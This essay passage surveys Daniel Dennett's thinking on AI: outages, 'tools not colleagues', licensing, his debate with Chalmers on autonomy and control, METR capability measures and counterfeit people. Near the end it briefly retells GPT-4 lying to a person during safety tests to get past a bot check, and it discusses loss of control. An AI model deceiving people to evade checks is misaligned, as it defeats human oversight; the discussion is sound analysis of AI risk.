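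### If the Internet went down

Dennett's most dramatic claim, in 2015, was that people had become so dependent on the Internet that if it crashed, panic would set in and "we could destroy society in a few days". He added that it could happen any day. In an earlier answer on Edge, he had called the Internet "almost invulnerable" but not perfect, and asked whether hospitals, fire stations, supermarkets and pharmacies would keep going through a long disruption. García (2014), reporting for El País on Dennett's talk at that year's TED conference, quoted him as predicting waves of panic around the world. Dennett said the only hope was to survive the first 48 hours, and that people would need to build a lifeboat to do so.

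A run of failures in November 2026 offers a partial test. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists them. On 11 November a fault at Microsoft disrupted email and other office software worldwide. Two days later a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had outages the next day. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

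Society did not come close to destruction, but a crash of the Internet itself would be a far harder test. Several organisations lost particular systems, many of them only for hours, while nearly everything else kept working. There was some panic on a small scale. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that the disruptions set off panic buying, which suggests that Dennett was right to worry about people's reactions as well as the equipment. Jake Smith, who makes political videos, told the Associated Press that the outages had made people realise how much of their lives they had "handed over" to systems they do not fully understand, and that this gave them "a sense of helplessness".

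The outages give much less support to the idea that clueless machines hold too much authority. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure, and AI was only indirectly involved in the NSA's. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations rushed to patch them before hackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Looking for the flaws and patching them quickly were each sensible on their own.

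## The 2019 chapter and debate: tools, not colleagues

Dennett set out what people should do about clueless machines in his chapter "What Can We Do?". It appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection edited by John Brockman. The collection began as an attempt to update *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wired published an adaptation of the chapter in February 2019.

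### From "helpless by themselves" to tools

Wiener thought the real danger was that some people would use machines, though "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Dennett built his proposal on that almost offhand phrase. He took it to mean that the machines of 2019 were not agents, because nobody could move them by giving them reasons, which was Kant's test. A person can talk a colleague out of a bad plan, or blame the colleague for going ahead anyway, but can't do either with a calculator. Dennett wanted political and legal measures to keep AI a tool like the calculator. "We're making tools, not colleagues," he wrote, and he thought the great danger was failing to appreciate the difference.

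The best such tool would be something like an oracle, with no conscience, fear of death or personality. It would give answers, some of them false, and people would decide what to do with them.

Dennett went further in Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, recorded in June 2019. "Smart tools, we can control. Artificial colleagues, we can't," he said. He also said he had some early thoughts about how to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). Asked about the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that AGI would begin a radically new phase of life on Earth, he replied that a version of this was true and that people should therefore prevent it. Four years earlier he had compared the singularity to a playground legend, and he still thought AGI was a long way off, but he clearly thought it could do harm.

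### Why a robot could not sign a contract

Dennett once challenged a seminar at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than its owner's. The problem was how a robot could deserve the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not how it could understand the clauses. Small children, for example, do not have that status.

He argued that a robot, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise, because it would have nothing to fear from breaking one. Prison would barely inconvenience it unless engineers gave it a craving to wander, and a cunning robot might disable the craving. Dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software. Dennett asked readers to imagine that people had backups too. Someone backed up on Friday could dive off a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday, and the backup would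 wake up on Sunday morning with no memory of the fall.

The argument is strong against a robot with nothing to lose, but a robot with goals could have a lot to lose. Suppose a trading robot needs its £1 million to carry out its plans. A court that takes the money will set those plans back however many backups the robot has, because copying the software doesn't copy the money. Companies make binding contracts even though nobody can put a company in prison. A court might still struggle to find every copy of a robot, or to decide which copy should answer for a promise one of them made.

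Even if Dennett was right, he had only given a reason to deny robots legal standing. A company might still build a powerful agent that no penalty can deter, and such an agent is more dangerous than one that fears punishment.

### Licences, liability and an inverted Turing test

Dennett proposed that the law should hold people accountable if they encourage others to trust a system more than it deserves. Operators of powerful systems would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and a bond to cover the harm they might cause. He expected insurers to press makers to search for weaknesses and reveal them. Makers would also have to list the kinds of question their systems could not responsibly answer, and he thought these lists would be much longer than the lists of side effects in drug advertisements. Makers would face heavy penalties for "overlooking" flaws.

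To get a licence, an operator would take an inverted Turing test. The operator takes the role of the judge, whom the machine must fool in Turing's version, and passes only by finding the system's gaps and the places where it oversteps its limits. A doctor who could do this would be better at judging which cases not to give to a diagnostic machine. Dennett admitted that the training would cultivate an "ugly talent", since refusing to treat an apparent person as a person is uncomfortably close to racism.

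The test also gets harder as machines improve. If a system gets one answer in 20 wrong, a candidate who asks 60 random questions has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the candidate needs about 3,000 questions for the same chance. A skilled candidate would need fewer questions by looking where mistakes are likely, but would first have to know where to look. Professional testers have trouble too. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

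Licensing would be easier to enforce for a hospital's diagnostic system than for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. Holding the makers liable would cover both.

### The debate in Brooklyn

On 9 March 2019, more than 1,200 people came to Pioneer Works, an arts centre in Brooklyn, to hear Dennett and Chalmers discuss whether superintelligence was impossible. In Brockman's transcript, Dennett says he agrees with almost everything in Chalmers's opening statement but would put the emphasis elsewhere. Neither man expected human-level AI soon. Chalmers said it would not arrive within twenty years but might within the century.

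Dennett and Chalmers differed over whether people would be content with tools. Chalmers called Dennett's vision beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. Dennett had used the example of Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the driver. Chalmers replied that Tesla's cars had once worked that way too, until the company added a button that let the car follow the route itself on some roads. He expected armies to make the same change. A system might at first only advise soldiers on targets, but in a serious war it would be so much faster than they were that commanders would let it fire. Finance and science offered similar incentives to remove the human from the loop.

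Chalmers also doubted that voluntary principles would hold. He had attended a conference at Asilomar, California, where participants agreed on 23 principles, including one against an AI arms race. But when he asked an audience at West Point, the US military academy, whether the military would want to prevent superintelligence, they said no, because they thought an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

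Dennett first replied that people do not want that much autonomy in a machine. He equated autonomy with free will, and mentioned a *Dilbert* cartoon in which a self-driving car objects to its "slave name". He then conceded that if market pressures and cleverness made genuinely autonomous AI inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He was more immediately afraid that people would give machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

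Dennett's own 2015 essay supports Chalmers on this point, since letting a machine act on its own advice is one more step that makes sense at the time. A licensing law might slow this within a country but would do little to stop two countries that each fear the other will go first.

The two men were closer to agreement on control. Dennett saw two ways to build an agent out of the pattern-finding systems of the time. One was for engineers to choose its goals and install them from the top down, along with something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought the result would be brittle and much harder to achieve than people supposed. The other way was to let agents learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control", and the makers would not decide how much autonomy the systems had.

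Chalmers agreed that learning and evolution make systems hard to control. Developers choose the objective function, the measure of success that training pushes a system to maximise, but not how the system maximises it. If they want people to be happy and measure happiness by smiles, the system might plaster smiles on everyone's face.

Dennett said he was "not deathly afraid right now" because the people who expected such agents soon were wrong by orders of magnitude. He put IBM's Watson at "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that turning Watson into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work and that nobody yet knew how.

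### Stuart Russell's question

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Dennett whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and tools, the two categories into which Dennett seemed to divide AI systems. Russell had in mind programs that pursue explicit goals in the real world, as AlphaGo does on a Go board, and that could be arbitrarily competent without being conscious. He also asked whether such programs would become conscious as they improved, and how to prevent it.

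Dennett granted that very intelligent systems could be "not conscious in any interesting way". In his view they would lack the ability to examine their own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He thought humans were the only animals that could do this. A machine could analyse causes, or do something that looked like conscious hypothesis testing, without this ability.

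This was a reasonable answer about consciousness, but it left open whether such systems would be safe. A system does not need to examine its own inner states to pursue a bad goal effectively. Chalmers had already said that for human survival "what's really going to matter is what those systems can do", and had defined an autonomous system simply as one with a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Dennett objected to artificial colleagues because they would have rights and could not be held to their promises. Neither objection addresses how people would control a capable agent that was not a colleague in his sense.

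Dennett's theory of mind also gives reason to look at the middle ground. When he discussed animal minds with Shevlin, he rejected sharp lines and said there would always be "lots of intermediate cases". There are also many intermediate cases between a route planner and a colleague, and a company could build them one after another while calling each one a tool.

### What agents could do by 2026

METR tracks progress by what it calls the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives some earlier results, starting with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives figures for two later models, released only two and a half months apart. The most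 recent figure is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

| System | Time a person needs for the task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | emptysqua.re |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | emptysqua.re |
| o3 | nearly 2 hours | emptysqua.re |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
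| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | Faisal |

Going from two seconds to a 40-hour week takes about sixteen doublings. The later figures are rough because METR has fewer very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. Cotra, who works there, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even 5.3 hours is far beyond what any AI system available when Dennett and Chalmers met could manage.

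Companies sell these systems as agents, much as Chalmers expected. A driver using Google Maps can question every turn, but someone who gives an agent a day's programming may see only the finished work, after the agent has made hundreds of small decisions. These agents act on goals, which Dennett's oracles were not supposed to do, but they are not colleagues in his sense because they bear no responsibility for what they do. His fear of giving machines more autonomy than they can handle looks well founded, because an agent with a time horizon of a week fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

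AI models' judgement also lags behind their technical skill. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit Dennett's picture of competence exceeding understanding, although they describe only the models of 2026.

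His claims about what machines could not yet do have held up less well. In the Wired piece he wrote that machines lacked the goals, self-criticism and capacity for innovation that would let them "transcend their databases" by thinking about their own thinking. By late 2026, AI agents were pursuing goals, usually set by people, through tasks that would take a person a week. This presumably requires them to notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

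Dennett had hedged his claim with the word "yet", and part of it may still be true, because the time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can finish, not whether the agent can reflect on its own goals.

Nobody can check the Watson estimate directly, because there is no scale for measuring a percentage of a conscious AI. But it was a misleading guide to how long people would have to wait. Dennett told Shevlin in 2019 that making Watson able to hold a conversation would take another thousand person-centuries of brilliant work. ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public by the end of 2022. Its developers had trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text rather than extending Watson, so Dennett had based his estimate on the wrong starting point. They used the kind of deep learning whose success had already left him, as he told Shevlin, "pretty much gobsmacked".

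This also matters for his warning about control. In 2019 Dennett reassured himself that agents built bottom-up, which learn most of what they do instead of having engineers install it, were far off. The industry then took something close to that route.

### Counterfeit people and the 2023 statement

Dennett said in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) that large language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". By then he was giving almost all his energy to warning people about AI.

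Dennett gave his main warning in "The Problem of Counterfeit People", an essay published in The Atlantic in May 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprints long extracts. He argued that AI now let anyone create fake people who could pass for real online, and called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He thought they would destroy the trust on which democracy depends and persuade people to support policies that left them open to even more manipulation. He had raised a narrower version of this worry in the 2019 chapter, where he warned that forged recordings would end the brief period in which photographs counted as evidence.

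Dennett wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money. Manufacturers would build in watermarks like the pattern that protects most banknotes, and phones and computers would warn users when they detected a fake. Anyone who disabled a watermark would face "horrific penalties", and AI companies would be liable for misuse of their products.

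Some readers at Daily Nous thought this was hard to reconcile with Dennett's philosophy. He had long argued that something has beliefs and goals to the extent that people can predict its behavior by treating it as if it had them, an approach he called the intentional stance. These readers asked how he could call a chatbot a counterfeit person if treating it as a person is useful. Others answered that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. That seems right, since a chess program can, in Dennett's "sorta" sense, want to protect its queen without being a person.

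The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, took the danger seriously but questioned the comparison with money. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argued that counterfeiting had mostly harmed rulers, who needed to control the currency, and that legislatures dropped the death penalty for it in the nineteenth century. He worried that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact and create a surveillance society, which would also undermine trust.

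In 2019 Dennett had stressed that machines were helpless by themselves, but in this essay he wrote that losing control of AI was "a real possibility" because, unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons could reproduce. He explained to Tufts Now that anything that copies itself accurately, with occasional mutations, will evolve. People domesticate animals by controlling their reproduction, but they do not control the reproduction of rats or bedbugs, which evolved to live alongside people anyway. He thought software of that kind had already arrived. This danger does not require a conscious or even very intelligent machine, because rats and viruses can do great damage without a plan to take over the world.

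At the end of the same month, Dennett's name appeared on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Chalmers and Russell also signed.

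By signing, Dennett publicly endorsed treating extinction from AI as a serious problem, which is hard to reconcile with his calling thoughts of the singularity an imprudent pastime in 2012. But the statement gives no probability or date and does not mention superintelligence. Another signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote within days in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panicking.

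Dennett did not mention the statement when he spoke to Tufts Now that autumn, though he called himself "an alarmist" and said he was trying to scare people. He said the most pressing problem was the destruction of human trust, which could destroy civilisation. He also retold a story about GPT-4 lying to a person during safety tests to get past a check meant to block bots. Most likely, he signed with counterfeit people and runaway software in mind, and was willing to endorse a sentence that also covered other people's fears.

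Dennett still did not accept the usual picture of an AI takeover when an interviewer asked him about the existential threat from machines shortly before his death in April 2024. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he describes thinkers who foresee an AGI "becoming conscious, becoming alive and taking over the world and enslaving us", and adds, "Yawn!" He was dismissing a scenario in which the AGI is conscious, which neither Chalmers's argument nor Russell's question had required.
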